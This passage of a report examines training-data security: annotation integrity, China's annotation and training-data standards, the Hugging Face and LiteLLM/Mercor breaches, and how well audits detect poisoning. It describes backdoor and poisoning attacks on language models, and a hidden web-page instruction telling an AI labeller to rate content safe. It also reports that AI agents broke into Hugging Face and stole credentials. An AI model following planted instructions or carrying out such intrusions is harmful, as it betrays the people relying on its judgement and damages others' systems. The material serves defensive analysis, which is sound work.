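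Replacing people's ratings with automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct, prevents false ratings but leaves the rest of the training data open to attack. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data planted a backdoor in a model trained with such checks.

### Models as labellers

Language models are now good enough to do much of this labelling. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini marked answers to mathematics questions as right or wrong and agreed with paid students on 91–95% of them, depending on the dataset. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 items on which models had disagreed with annotators and found that the annotators had made many of the mistakes. It warns against simply raising the models' scores in response, since both the models and the annotators may also have been wrong on items where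 they agreed.

People and models can catch each other's mistakes. Volkov and colleagues describe difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators. When the annotators saw the model's answers, they accepted or partly adopted them about half the time. In the other half, the annotators were right. This is a good reason to use both, provided the annotators make up their own minds.

Annotators who secretly use a chatbot undermine these checks. If three annotators paste the same question into the same chatbot, the developer pays for three opinions but gets only one, and the agreement score is still very high. Hidden test items don't help if the chatbot can answer them. A rating is a number, so it has no writing style that might reveal the use of a chatbot. A chatbot can also write the short justifications that NVIDIA asked for.

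A model labeller also reads text that strangers wrote, and some of it may be addressed to the model. A web page could include a line, invisible to human visitors, telling any AI system to rate the page as safe. The model receives its instructions and the page as one stretch of text, so it may follow the line on the page instead of its instructions. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* provides related evidence that altering the inputs can reverse automated raters' preferences. But the alterations were computed changes and paraphrases, so the results don't show how often a plainly written instruction would work.

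### China's annotation standard

GB/T 45674-2025, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Security Specification*, sets rules for the people, tools and checks involved in labelling. It comes from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, and took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tsinghua University and two police research bodies helped draft it. The standard lists data theft, leaks, poisoning and harmful output as the main risks.

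This standard is a recommended one, but other documents give it some authority. According to CSET's translation, GB/T 45654-2025, the standard for generative AI services, can be used together with it for labelling. *面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南* (2025), a draft industry guide to lawful labelling, lists it as an indispensable reference.

The standard divides labels into functional ones, which teach a model to do tasks, and safety ones, which teach it to respond safely. One functional example pairs a description of Beijing for a traveller with a bad answer that recommends Nanjing instead. The safety examples include a refusal to help someone download pirated software. They also include an explanation of why perpetual motion machines are impossible, because the standard treats serious scientific error as a safety risk.

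The organiser of the labelling must assess its platform regularly, fix any weaknesses and keep logs detailed enough to trace what happened to the data. Annotators who work together need a room with controlled access, and those who work elsewhere need secure devices and connections. Any generative AI tool that helps with the labelling must comply with the laws on such services.

Functional and safety labels need separate written rules that explain, with examples, how to recognise risky content and wrong labels, and what to do in an emergency. Annotators take a course and then an exam on the law, the rules, the tools, risk and data security, and only those who pass may work. They retake both regularly or when the rules change substantially. In China Youth Daily, Pang puts ethical standards and political and social sensitivity first among the qualities his students need, ahead of logical thinking.

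The standard defines four roles. An executor labels the data, a reviewer checks it, an arbitrator settles disagreements, and a supervisor inspects samples of everyone's work. The executor and reviewer of a task must be different people. Anyone who leaves, or loses their qualification over a security problem, must lose access at once.

For functional labels, people check a sample from every batch. They send inaccurate items back for relabelling, but if they find illegal or undesirable information, the organiser must discard the whole batch. A reviewer must approve every safety label, and a batch is void if more than 5% of its safety labels fail. The record of each correction includes both versions, both annotators and the times.

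CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates the 2024 draft, which differs from the final text in several ways.

| | 2024 draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels | At least 30% of fine-tuning labels | At least 3% of all labels |
| Labels for each listed risk | No figure | At least 200 |
| Combining roles in one task | Not allowed | Not allowed for executor and reviewer |
| Platforms | Preferably Chinese-made | No preference |
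| Sensitive personal data | Check for it and anonymise it | No separate rule |

The final text only recommends both figures for safety labels ("should"), although most of the standard's provisions are requirements ("shall"). In a dataset the size of NVIDIA's, 3% would be 1,214 labels, enough for only six risks at 200 each. The list of risks is much longer, so the figure of 200 is more demanding for smaller datasets.

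### Testing the rules

The standard deals reasonably well with honest mistakes. Retraining people when the rules change fits the experience of Volkov and colleagues, who had to keep revising their guidelines as annotators found new problems. But reviewers don't have to know more about the subject than executors, so they could approve the sidewinder's wrong label. The standard also doesn't require more than one person to label each item, and the arbitrator is needed only when people disagree.

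The standard requires an exam, a reviewer and a supervisor to catch careless annotators, but not hidden test items, which would be easy to add.

The rules for safety labels protect against hostile annotators much better than the rules for functional labels do. Rando and Tramèr's attacker marks openly harmful answers as good, which an honest reviewer who reads every label should notice. The attacker would therefore need a reviewer's help. Pairing annotators with reviewers at random would make that harder to arrange, but the standard doesn't require it.

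The standard requires only a spot check of functional labels and sets no sample size. If 0.5% of the labels in a large batch are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has about a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 500 has about a 92% chance. The checker still has to recognise the poisoned label, and the standard then prescribes relabelling only that item. The organiser could use the logs to check all of that annotator's work, and the standard would be considerably stronger if it required this.

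The rule on discarding batches also makes sabotage easy. If someone adds one piece of illegal content to a functional batch and a checker finds it, everyone else's work on that batch is lost.

The standard pays the least attention to models. Its separation of roles applies to people, so the same model could label a batch and run the automatic check, repeating its own mistakes, with only a human spot check afterwards. The standard has no specific rule on hidden instructions or on annotators who privately consult a chatbot, although supervision in a shared room would make consulting one harder. Its courses and exams also don't suit the ordinary users in Hillel and colleagues' attack, whose votes can still end up in the training data.

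## Securing the tools, contractors and records behind a dataset

An intruder who breaks into a labelling platform can read or change labels without working as an annotator. Crawlers, file converters and filters carry a similar risk. They have to open files from strangers, and they store passwords and digital keys so that they can reach storage, databases and the finished dataset without someone logging in at every step. Anyone who takes over one of these programs can use those passwords and keys.

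### Datasets that run code

Some datasets come with a loading script, a short program that downloads and unpacks the data. The script runs with the user's permissions, so a hidden command in it can copy passwords before anyone has looked at the data. Python's pickle format, which stores program objects, has the same weakness because opening a pickle file can run instructions inside it. Tables in formats such as CSV hold only values and are much safer.

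In the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, Hugging Face explained that it had switched off previews for datasets with scripts because people were abusing them. It advised uploaders to use CSV or a similar format, and later removed support for scripts from its data-loading library.

In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on Hugging Face's own servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker used both a loader that accepted code from outside and a template injection, in which a program filling in a text template runs part of the attacker's text as a command. The code ran on a worker, one of the machines that process uploaded datasets. From there the attacker took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal clusters.

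The attacker reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The attacker was a system of AI agents, and its log held more than 17,000 events. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents ran on OpenAI's models.

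A content filter would probably not have stopped this attack, because it checks the items in a dataset and the harmful code was in the loader and the configuration. Opening unknown datasets on an isolated machine with no valuable credentials helps more.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

Mercor is a three-year-old company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that it confirmed a breach in spring 2026, when its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. This was a supply-chain attack, meaning they tampered with software their victims already trusted.

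LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner. Together with LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and the letter that Mercor sent to affected experts, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), their account gives this sequence:

1. LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy without specifying a version, and so ran one that attackers had compromised.
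2. Every step of the release system shared one environment, which also held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could read them.
3. On 24 March 2026, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which most Python users install packages.
4. On each computer that installed them, the malicious versions looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attackers.
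5. Between 24 and 30 March, an intruder used this access to get into some of Mercor's systems and download data.

PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM, but the intruder had access to Mercor's systems for up to six days. Removing malicious software doesn't cancel the passwords it has already stolen, so victims have to replace every credential that was on the affected machine.

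Users who had pinned LiteLLM to an exact version were safe unless they had pinned one of the two compromised versions. Some of the users at risk had not chosen to install LiteLLM, because another package installed it automatically. Reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the attack, since the attackers changed only the packages on PyPI.

### What the intruders took

Security researchers attribute the malicious code to a group called TeamPCP, but another gang, Lapsus$, claimed the theft from Mercor. It said it had up to four terabytes of data, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, according to Nolan. A law firm's summary of a legal complaint, Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, gives a breakdown:

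| Alleged contents | Amount |
|---|---|
| Candidate records, such as résumés and Social Security numbers | 211 gigabytes |
| Interview recordings and identity documents | about 3 terabytes |
| Source code and internal systems data | 939 gigabytes |

These figures in the complaint come from public reporting. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) gives the same figure for source code and attributes it to Lapsus$, so the match is not independent confirmation.

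Mercor (2026) says that the breach affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. The State of Indiana's public list of breaches (2026) gives a total of 21,677 people, equal to about 0.4% of that number. An early class action covered more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The lower figure dates from after the investigation and is probably the better count of people Mercor had to notify. It may leave out people who had only less sensitive details exposed, such as a résumé.

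AI developers also worried about the exposure of their labelling instructions and examples, which reveal what they are trying to teach their models. These would help a competitor, or a dishonest annotator who wants to know what the reviewers look for. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets and details of secret projects had leaked. Mercor says the effect on customers' information was very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It shared its findings about each customer only with that customer, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

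Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated whether its training data had leaked but kept its projects going, and said the breach did not involve its users' data (GRC Report, *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*). In June, Mercor announced that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, but in July *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost Meta as a client because of the breach. Both can be true if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab. The damage to Mercor's business looks small, since by July it was discussing a valuation twice that of the previous October.

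Customers who keep labelling on their own platforms reduce the amount of data a contractor can lose, though the contractor still holds its workers' personal records. They also need to monitor access settings, because a contractor can expose project files by leaving a shared folder open to anyone with the link.

Mercor's public statements describe stolen data and do not mention altered labels. But an intruder who can download a dataset may also be able to change it, and a customer can rule out changes only by comparing the data with a trustworthy record from before the breach.

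### A hash check on a changed image

Such a record usually consists of hashes. Suppose a dataset lists a photo on the bicycle shop's website with the caption "disc brake". To keep the arithmetic short, the photo has only four pixels, with brightness values of 12, 200, 35 and 90. A toy hash starts at 0. For each pixel, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the pixel's value and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997:

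0 → 12 → 572 → 818 → 523

The dataset's maker publishes the number 523 next to the photo's address. A year later, a developer downloads whatever is at that address and repeats the calculation.

| What happened to the photo | Pixel values | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12, 200, 35, 90 | 523 | Accept |
| The website compressed it again | 12, 200, 36, 90 | 554 | Reject |
| A new owner of the domain replaced it | 240, 15, 60, 180 | 856 | Reject |

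The check catches the replacement image that an attacker could serve from a lapsed domain. But it also rejects the compressed photo, which looks the same to a person. The size of the difference between two hashes doesn't depend on how much the image changed, so the developer can't fix this by accepting hashes close to 523. This is why so many harmless images failed in the older dataset that Carlini and colleagues checked.

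A perceptual hash, such as the one PhotoDNA uses, describes roughly what an image looks like, so it tolerates small changes. That tolerance is also a weakness here, because a backdoor trigger can be a single altered pixel, and a perceptual hash might well match the altered photo to the original. A developer can avoid most false alarms by keeping its own copy from the first download and hashing that, since no website will recompress it. This takes storage and may raise copyright problems that a list of links avoids.

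An attacker could find another picture with the same toy hash by trying about a thousand, because the hash has only 997 possible results. SHA-256, a standard hash, has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given one.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the maker listed it. If the photo shows a rim brake but is captioned "disc brake", the caption was wrong from the start, and the hash will still match. If an attacker had replaced the photo before the maker listed it, the maker would have published the hash of the replacement. The hash also doesn't cover the caption, so anyone who can edit the list can change "disc brake" to something else without affecting the check. The maker should hash the image and caption together.

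### Signatures, logs and versions

An intruder who can replace a file can often replace the hash published next to it. A digital signature is harder to replace. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who takes over the download site can swap the file but cannot sign the new one without the secret key.

In the LiteLLM attack, the malicious packages matched their listed hashes because PyPI computes hashes from whatever someone uploads. A signature would have exposed the packages only if the secret signing key had been out of the scanner's reach, and LiteLLM's other release credentials were not. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the program, though users of the official image had escaped the attack. For the packages on PyPI, Dholakia and Jaff describe a move to credentials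 that expire quickly, which leaves a thief less time to use them.

LiteLLM also compared its older releases with the public source code. The same comparison would have exposed the malicious versions, because they did not match the source. A buyer of training data could similarly run the supplier's filters on the raw files and compare hashes of the results with those of the delivered dataset. This works only if every step produces identical output each time, and steps that use language models often produce different output from one run to the next.

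Provenance, the record of where an item came from and what has been done to it, needs protection as well. In an append-only log, people can add entries but cannot quietly change old ones. One way to build it is to include the previous hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth entry, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and H is the hash function. Suppose entry 40 records that an annotator scored a pair of answers −2. If an intruder changes the score to 2, h₄₀ changes, and so does every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes, so an outside party, such as the customer, should regularly receive a copy of the latest one.

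The log cannot tell an honest score from a bribed one, because the bribed annotator has permission to enter it.

Versioned datasets keep every release fixed under its own name and hash. Mercor's customers could use a version from before 24 March to look for changed labels, or go back to it if they found any. A single hash for a whole dataset shows that something has changed but not what. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing each item, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. For a billion items this takes about 30 levels, so a developer who trusts the final hash needs only about 30 others to check any one item. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for the 3.15 billion web documents in *Olmo 3* would fill only about 100 gigabytes.

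Old versions also preserve material that someone had good reason to delete, such as the links to suspected abuse images in the original LAION-5B. Developers can restrict access to the old versions they hold, but not to copies the public has already downloaded.

### Lists of components

A software bill of materials lists every package in a program, with its version. A similar list for a dataset would name the sources, their versions and hashes, the filters and models that processed them, and the contractors who added labels. Official security guidance recommends keeping such records.

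A list of components is useful when someone discovers a problem in one of them. OSV is a public database of flaws in open-source software. Its official record of the malicious LiteLLM releases, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), identifies the package in a form that programs can read, so a developer with a complete list can search it for the package automatically. The list has to include indirect components, because many people got LiteLLM through another package. Similarly, a developer who lists only the dataset LAION-Aesthetics may not realise that a warning about the larger LAION collection also applies to it.

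A list that a company updates once a week could easily miss a package that was available for 40 minutes. With pinning, the computer installs only the versions on the list. Dholakia and Jaff plan to pin packages by hash as well, which also blocks a file that was changed but kept its old version number. They recommend waiting before moving to a new version, to give others time to find problems. Even a one-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM. It would also delay urgent security fixes by a day, so a company that adopts a waiting period needs someone who can approve exceptions quickly.

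## China's standard for pre-training and fine-tuning data

China has written many of these precautions into a national standard for training data, GB/T 45652-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets rules for collecting, preparing and using data, and gives instructions for checking that providers have followed them. It covers anyone who offers generative AI to the public. TC260 drafted it with universities, state laboratories, a police research institute and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Xiaomi.

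Like the annotation standard, it is a recommended standard. In the Chinese text, 应 ("shall") marks a requirement that a provider must meet to comply, and 宜 ("should") marks a recommendation, which is optional under the instructions for assessors.

### The risk list and the filing system

Most of the limits concern illegal and undesirable information. GB/T 45652 uses the definition of this information from GB/T 45654-2025, the general standard for generative AI services, which took effect on the same day. In CSET's translation, an appendix to GB/T 45654-2025 lists 31 risks, 29 of which count towards the limits for training data.

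| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, using someone's likeness without permission, breaches of privacy |

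The other two risks are gross scientific error and unhelpful content. They concern services in fields such as medicine and finance and do not count towards the data limits.

The standard has no separate entry for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. However, Framework 2.0, a Chinese government document on AI risks, recommends excluding sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A provider could put some of this material under the standard's entry for terrorism or its general entry for content that the law prohibits, but scientific papers like those O'Brien and colleagues filtered out would probably pass the standard's filtering.

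These voluntary standards matter largely because of the filing system. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file with the local cyberspace authority. GB/T 45654 is meant to support that filing work, and its introduction suggests the option of using GB/T 45652 alongside it where training data is the main concern. A provider preparing to file therefore has good reason to follow both.

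By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 48 followed in January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert counts 72 more for March and April. Two foreign companies, Apple and Samsung, were among the providers of seven on-phone AI services that completed filing in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

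### Collecting the data

Before collecting the bicycle shop's repair guide, a Chinese developer must assess a sample of the shop's website. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or undesirable, the developer may not collect from the site. After collection, the developer must sample the data again and may train on it only if it meets the same limit.

Neither standard sets a minimum size for these samples. If a developer samples 20 pages from a site and one is bad, the site is exactly at the 5% limit and passes. A site where 10% of the pages are bad would pass this check about 39% of the time.

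GB/T 45654 also prohibits developers from collecting data whose owner has clearly refused collection, for example through a robots.txt file. This rule is firmer than Anthropic's promise to respect such files where appropriate.

Every outside source needs a record:

- For a website, the developer records the address.
- For a dataset from another organisation, the developer records its name and supplier and keeps the contract or licence. Under GB/T 45654, the developer may not use commercial data if the seller cannot vouch for its source, quality and safety and provide evidence.
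- For users' own input, the developer records the service, the user's identifier and the user's permission. That identifier would help in removing everything a hostile user had contributed, such as the one in Hillel and colleagues' experiment.

GB/T 45652 also requires several sources for each type of data, such as images, code or text in a given language. The assessment requires at least two sources, each supplying at least 1% of the total. This does little to limit dependence on one source, since a single source can still supply 99%.

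The 1% rule is also hard to reconcile with the 5% rule. GB/T 45654 counts a single domain name as a source. If every source must supply at least 1% of the English text, there can be no more than 100 sources, and a web crawl draws on far more websites than that. The developer could count the whole crawl as one source, but then the 5% limit would apply to the crawl's average, and one harmful website would barely change it. Developers probably count whole collections for the 1% rule and domains for the 5% rule.

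### Filtering, origins and foreign data

Before training, a provider must filter all the data with keyword lists, classifiers, human spot checks or other methods, and record what it did. Each language needs its own lists and classifiers, and images, audio and video need their own tools. GB/T 45654's reference methods describe a keyword list of at least 10,000 terms, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The provider updates the list at least once a week.

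These rules measure how much bad material remains in a dataset, but not how much good material a filter removes. A dataset could pass every content check in GB/T 45652 even if filtering had discarded half the data, or if it had used a keyword list like C4's, which removed African American Language at a much higher rate than other text. In GB/T 45654's assessment of finished chatbots, a model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions that it should answer, but there is no equivalent limit on how much good data a filter may remove.

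GB/T 45652 requires each item to carry metadata about its origin, such as the address of the web page or the name of the dataset. If someone discovers that an attacker bought a lapsed domain, the developer can find every item that came from it. But the metadata rule does not mention the date of collection, which the developer would need to separate pages collected before the sale from those collected after it. The assessment in GB/T 45654 does include a check for timestamps on data that a provider has collected itself. GB/T 45652 also does not require hashes, which would help the developer detect that an intruder had rewritten an item but left its web address unchanged.

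De-identification is only a recommendation. The actual requirement is that people have consented to the use of their personal information, or that the law allows it for another reason, and sensitive information needs separate consent. GB/T 45654 tests this on at least 4,000 random items, and all of them have to pass. If one item in 1,000 contained personal information without a legal basis, the chance of passing would be about

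0.999^4,000 ≈ 2%

A provider who trains on web text therefore depends heavily on the legal exceptions. De-identification may be worth the trouble for this reason alone.

On copyright, the provider must write a policy, put someone in charge of it, open a channel for complaints and warn users about the risks of generated content. The provider may not train on data that it has found to infringe someone's rights, so how much this protects authors depends on how thoroughly the provider checks.

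Each batch of training data that includes foreign data must also include a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, and neither standard gives a figure. CSET's translator points out that "foreign" means anything from outside mainland China, so a repair guide from a shop in Taipei or Hong Kong would count.

The general rules of GB/T 45652 require providers to encrypt data transfers, make backups, and keep batches separate and traceable. But they only recommend regular security tests of the tools that process the data, even though attackers got into Hugging Face through such tools.

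### Extra rules for fine-tuning

All of this applies to fine-tuning data too. A provider must also check that the data suits the purpose of the training, and look for factual errors and inappropriate wording. If another AI model generated the data, the provider must record which service and version produced it and when, and assess the risk that the new model will learn the other model's false statements.

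That record could help with the hidden traits in the subliminal learning experiments. Those traits mostly passed between models built on the same base, so a developer could use the record to avoid training a model on the output of another with the same base. The assessment for false statements would not help, because a list of random numbers contains none.

The standard requires that fine-tuning data contain no known risky content after filtering. Taken literally, this conflicts with the annotation standard, under which a model learns to refuse harmful requests from examples that contain such requests. The drafters presumably meant to exclude only content that a model might learn to produce.

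In its part on fine-tuning, the standard requires providers to promptly delete the intermediate and temporary files left by filtering. For pre-training, which produces far more rejected material, it sets only a general duty to have a deletion policy and follow it.

For specialised fields such as medicine, the provider must find and deal with misstatements, hidden misleading content, and invented or altered material. This requirement counts in the assessment, and it is the closest the binding part of the standard comes to a search for poisoned data.

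### The audit

A provider can carry out the assessment itself or bring in an outside organisation. Much of it consists of looking at documents and logs. The assessor reads at least 10% of the records on data sources, for instance, and checks the metadata of at least 1,000 items from each type of source. The main test of the content has two parts, and a provider has to pass both:

1. People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of risky content.
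2. Keyword lists, classifiers or similar tools check at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% must be free of it.

GB/T 45654 has the same thresholds but applies them to each type of data separately, so a provider with text and images needs 8,000 items checked by hand.

The reliability of a random sample depends almost entirely on its own size, so a sample of 4,000 can be reliable even for a dataset of a billion items. The sample can contain up to 160 failures and still pass. The table shows how often samples from different datasets would stay within that limit, assuming the checkers make no mistakes.

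| True share of bad items | Expected number in 4,000 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 120 | Over 99.9% |
| 4% | 160 | About half |
| 4.5% | 180 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.2% |

The hand check can therefore distinguish very well between a dataset with 3% recognisably bad material and one with 5%. At a minute per item it takes about 67 hours, which is worth the time for anyone who needs a rough estimate of that share.

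The machine check covers far more data than the hand check, but its result depends on how accurate the tools are. GB/T 45652 does not prevent a provider from auditing the data with the same classifier that filtered it. That classifier has already removed everything it recognises, so the audit would find almost nothing and give a score near 100%, whatever the classifier had missed. In that case only the hand check supplies new evidence.

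Both checks also depend on how assessors interpret the risk list, so two honest assessors could report quite different percentages for the same data. Copyright infringement is one of the 29 risks, and a strict assessor might count any article copied without permission, which would put many websites over 5%. "Harming the national image" is also hard to apply consistently.

Another part of the assessment seems to set a much stricter limit. The assessor samples at least 1,000 items that have been through the filter, and none may contain illegal or undesirable information unless the provider has recorded the problem and kept the item out of training. If 1% of the items contained such information, the chance of finding none in 1,000 would be 0.004%, yet the same dataset would easily pass the 96% test. The standard does not explain how to reconcile the two requirements. Perhaps the drafters only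 wanted providers to remove any such items found in the sample.

The percentage limits can detect unwanted material that is common in a dataset but not material that is rare, as LAION-5B shows. LAION's stricter cleaning removed 176 million links, or 3% of the dataset, mostly to exclude pornography. If the classifier was right about them, this material alone would have put the original version over the 2% allowed by the machine check. The 2,236 matches with known images of child abuse were about 0.00004% of the dataset, roughly one 50,000th of that limit. The duty to filter all data also applies to such images, but the audit would not reveal that a filter had missed them.

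### The clause on poisoning

Clause 4(n) of GB/T 45652 recommends that providers test pre-training and fine-tuning data for poisoning and repair or filter out any poisoned data they find. It says an attacker might add large amounts of wrongly labelled or irrelevant data to make the model worse in general, or add data with particular features to make it give wrong output for particular inputs. The first aim roughly corresponds to NIST's availability attacks, and the second to its targeted and backdoor attacks.

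This improves on the March 2024 draft. In CSET's translation, the draft names data poisoning as one of three kinds of risk but contains no rule on detecting it. The draft already included the percentages for the audit.

The Standardization Administration of China used the word 宜 ("should") in the clause on poisoned data. Detecting poisoned data is number 14 of the 15 general results in the assessment and one of four that are optional, so a provider can comply without addressing poisoning at all.

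The next result, number 15, is compulsory and requires providers to assess the authenticity (真实性) of their data. The rule is one sentence long and gives no method, and the assessor only checks documents, logs and equipment to see whether the provider carried out the assessment. A serious assessment could catch planted medical misinformation, because the text itself is false, but it would not help against the *Phantom Transfer* attack, whose poisoned answers included a correct temperature conversion.

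The standard does not explain why the search for poison is optional. A plausible reason is that nobody could verify compliance with a stricter rule. The expected result is that the provider "can identify" poisoned data, but a log with no detections may mean either that there was no poison or that the detector missed it. An assessor could check the detector by secretly planting harmless test items and counting how many the provider finds, but the standard does not include such a test.

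GB/T 45654 is stricter about the finished model. Providers must regularly check it for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by further fine-tuning. Assessors treat this as compulsory and look for a technical plan and records of the checks. The records show that someone searched, but a search can miss a backdoor if the tester never types its trigger. The two standards leave the same search optional for the training data, where an attacker would have planted the backdoor.

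### What the thresholds measure

The audit would hardly ever find a backdoor by luck. In the earlier example of a billion documents with 250 poisoned ones, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.1%

The machine check covers 100 million documents and allows two million of them to fail. If those documents are a random tenth of the data, about 25 of them are poisoned. The table compares this with a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, where 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages after a trigger.

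| | Pre-training data | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the dataset | 1 billion | 100,000 |
| Poisoned items | 250 | 90 |
| Expected in the hand check | 0.001 | 3.6 |
| Chance that the hand check includes any | 0.1% | 97% |
| Failures the hand check allows | 160 | 160 |
| Expected in the machine check | 25 | 9 |
| Failures the machine check allows | 2 million | 200 |

Checking a larger sample by hand would not solve the problem for pre-training data. The sample would need about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of including one of the 250, and reviewing them at one minute each would take one person around 100 years of work. For fine-tuning data, the sample is large enough but the pass threshold is far too lenient. A rule requiring a closer look whenever any suspicious item is found would be more useful than a pass rate.

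Even these numbers overstate how well the audit would detect poisoning, because they assume that a checker would mark a poisoned item as a failure. The audit counts risky content, such as incitement or defamation. A document that ends in gibberish, or a German answer to an English question, would count as clean, so the poison would add no failures.

Attacks with the first aim in clause 4(n), by contrast, have to affect a sizeable share of the data. If 1% of the items were wrongly labelled or irrelevant, the hand-checked sample would contain about 40 of them, and a person told to look for them could well notice a pattern. The Standardization Administration of China could add that instruction with almost no extra work.

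The two percentages measure how much of a dataset is recognisable, listed content, but they cannot measure the risk from material that does damage even in tiny amounts or from harmful items that look harmless.

### The case for a measurable baseline

Still, an exact limit is easier to check than a general promise to remove harmful material. An outsider cannot tell from Anthropic's one sentence on removing illegal content, for example, how much remains. An assessor with access to a Chinese provider's data can draw 4,000 items, count the failures and compare the result with the limit, and a second assessor can repeat the count. The public benefits less, because GB/T 45652 does not require providers to publish their results.

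The records of origin are probably more useful than the percentages, because they allow a developer to trace and remove data after someone discovers any kind of problem, including poisoning that no filter detected.

Many of the listed risks would also be uncontroversial elsewhere. CSET describes some of the risks in the February 2024 document on which TC260 based GB/T 45654, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, as widely recognised internationally. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers outside China say Chinese chatbots are often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. Data filtering may be only part of the reason, since developers also train and monitor their chatbots for safety. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment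 told the newspaper that, when used in English, Chinese models can be easier to trick into giving dangerous information than American ones.

### Political censorship

The main objection is that the standard uses the same rules to remove both abusive content and criticism of the government. CSET notes that "safety" in the draft included censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unfavourably. The final version refers to a list with the same political entries. According to Lawfare, the legal scholar Ge Chen argues that China's binding rules on generative AI have the same effect, because developers must in practice exclude whatever the Party considers politically sensitive.

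The audit counts a post about corruption by officials and a piece of violent pornography as one failure each, so a pass rate of 98% does not show what the provider removed to reach it.

The rule on domestic data may shift a model's politics as well. Woo points out that the state censors the Chinese internet before developers collect data from it, while foreign sites such as Wikipedia cover subjects like the Tiananmen Square massacre. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports on a study in *Nature* in which researchers trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

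The study also compared American models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. Osmonbekov adds that nothing in the study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated these models. But the results suggest that setting a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data is a political choice as well as a technical one. State-scripted news would easily pass the standard's filters, and it changed the Llama model much as planted comments changed the models in Graf and colleagues' experiment.

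Data filtering, however, seems to account for only part of the censorship. Woo reports that much of it disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. The researchers concluded that developers add most of the censorship after training. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works best on facts found in few documents, since many documents mention the events of 1989.

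Critics have also warned that searching the data for politically sensitive material slows training, according to Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024). Chinese developers have still built strong models, which by the end of 2025 scored well in international rankings while refusing to discuss Tiananmen.

### Enforcement

CSET considers it unclear how far the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 can be enforced, given the fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. Enforcement of GB/T 45652 is also uncertain, because providers may assess themselves and the standard contains no penalties.

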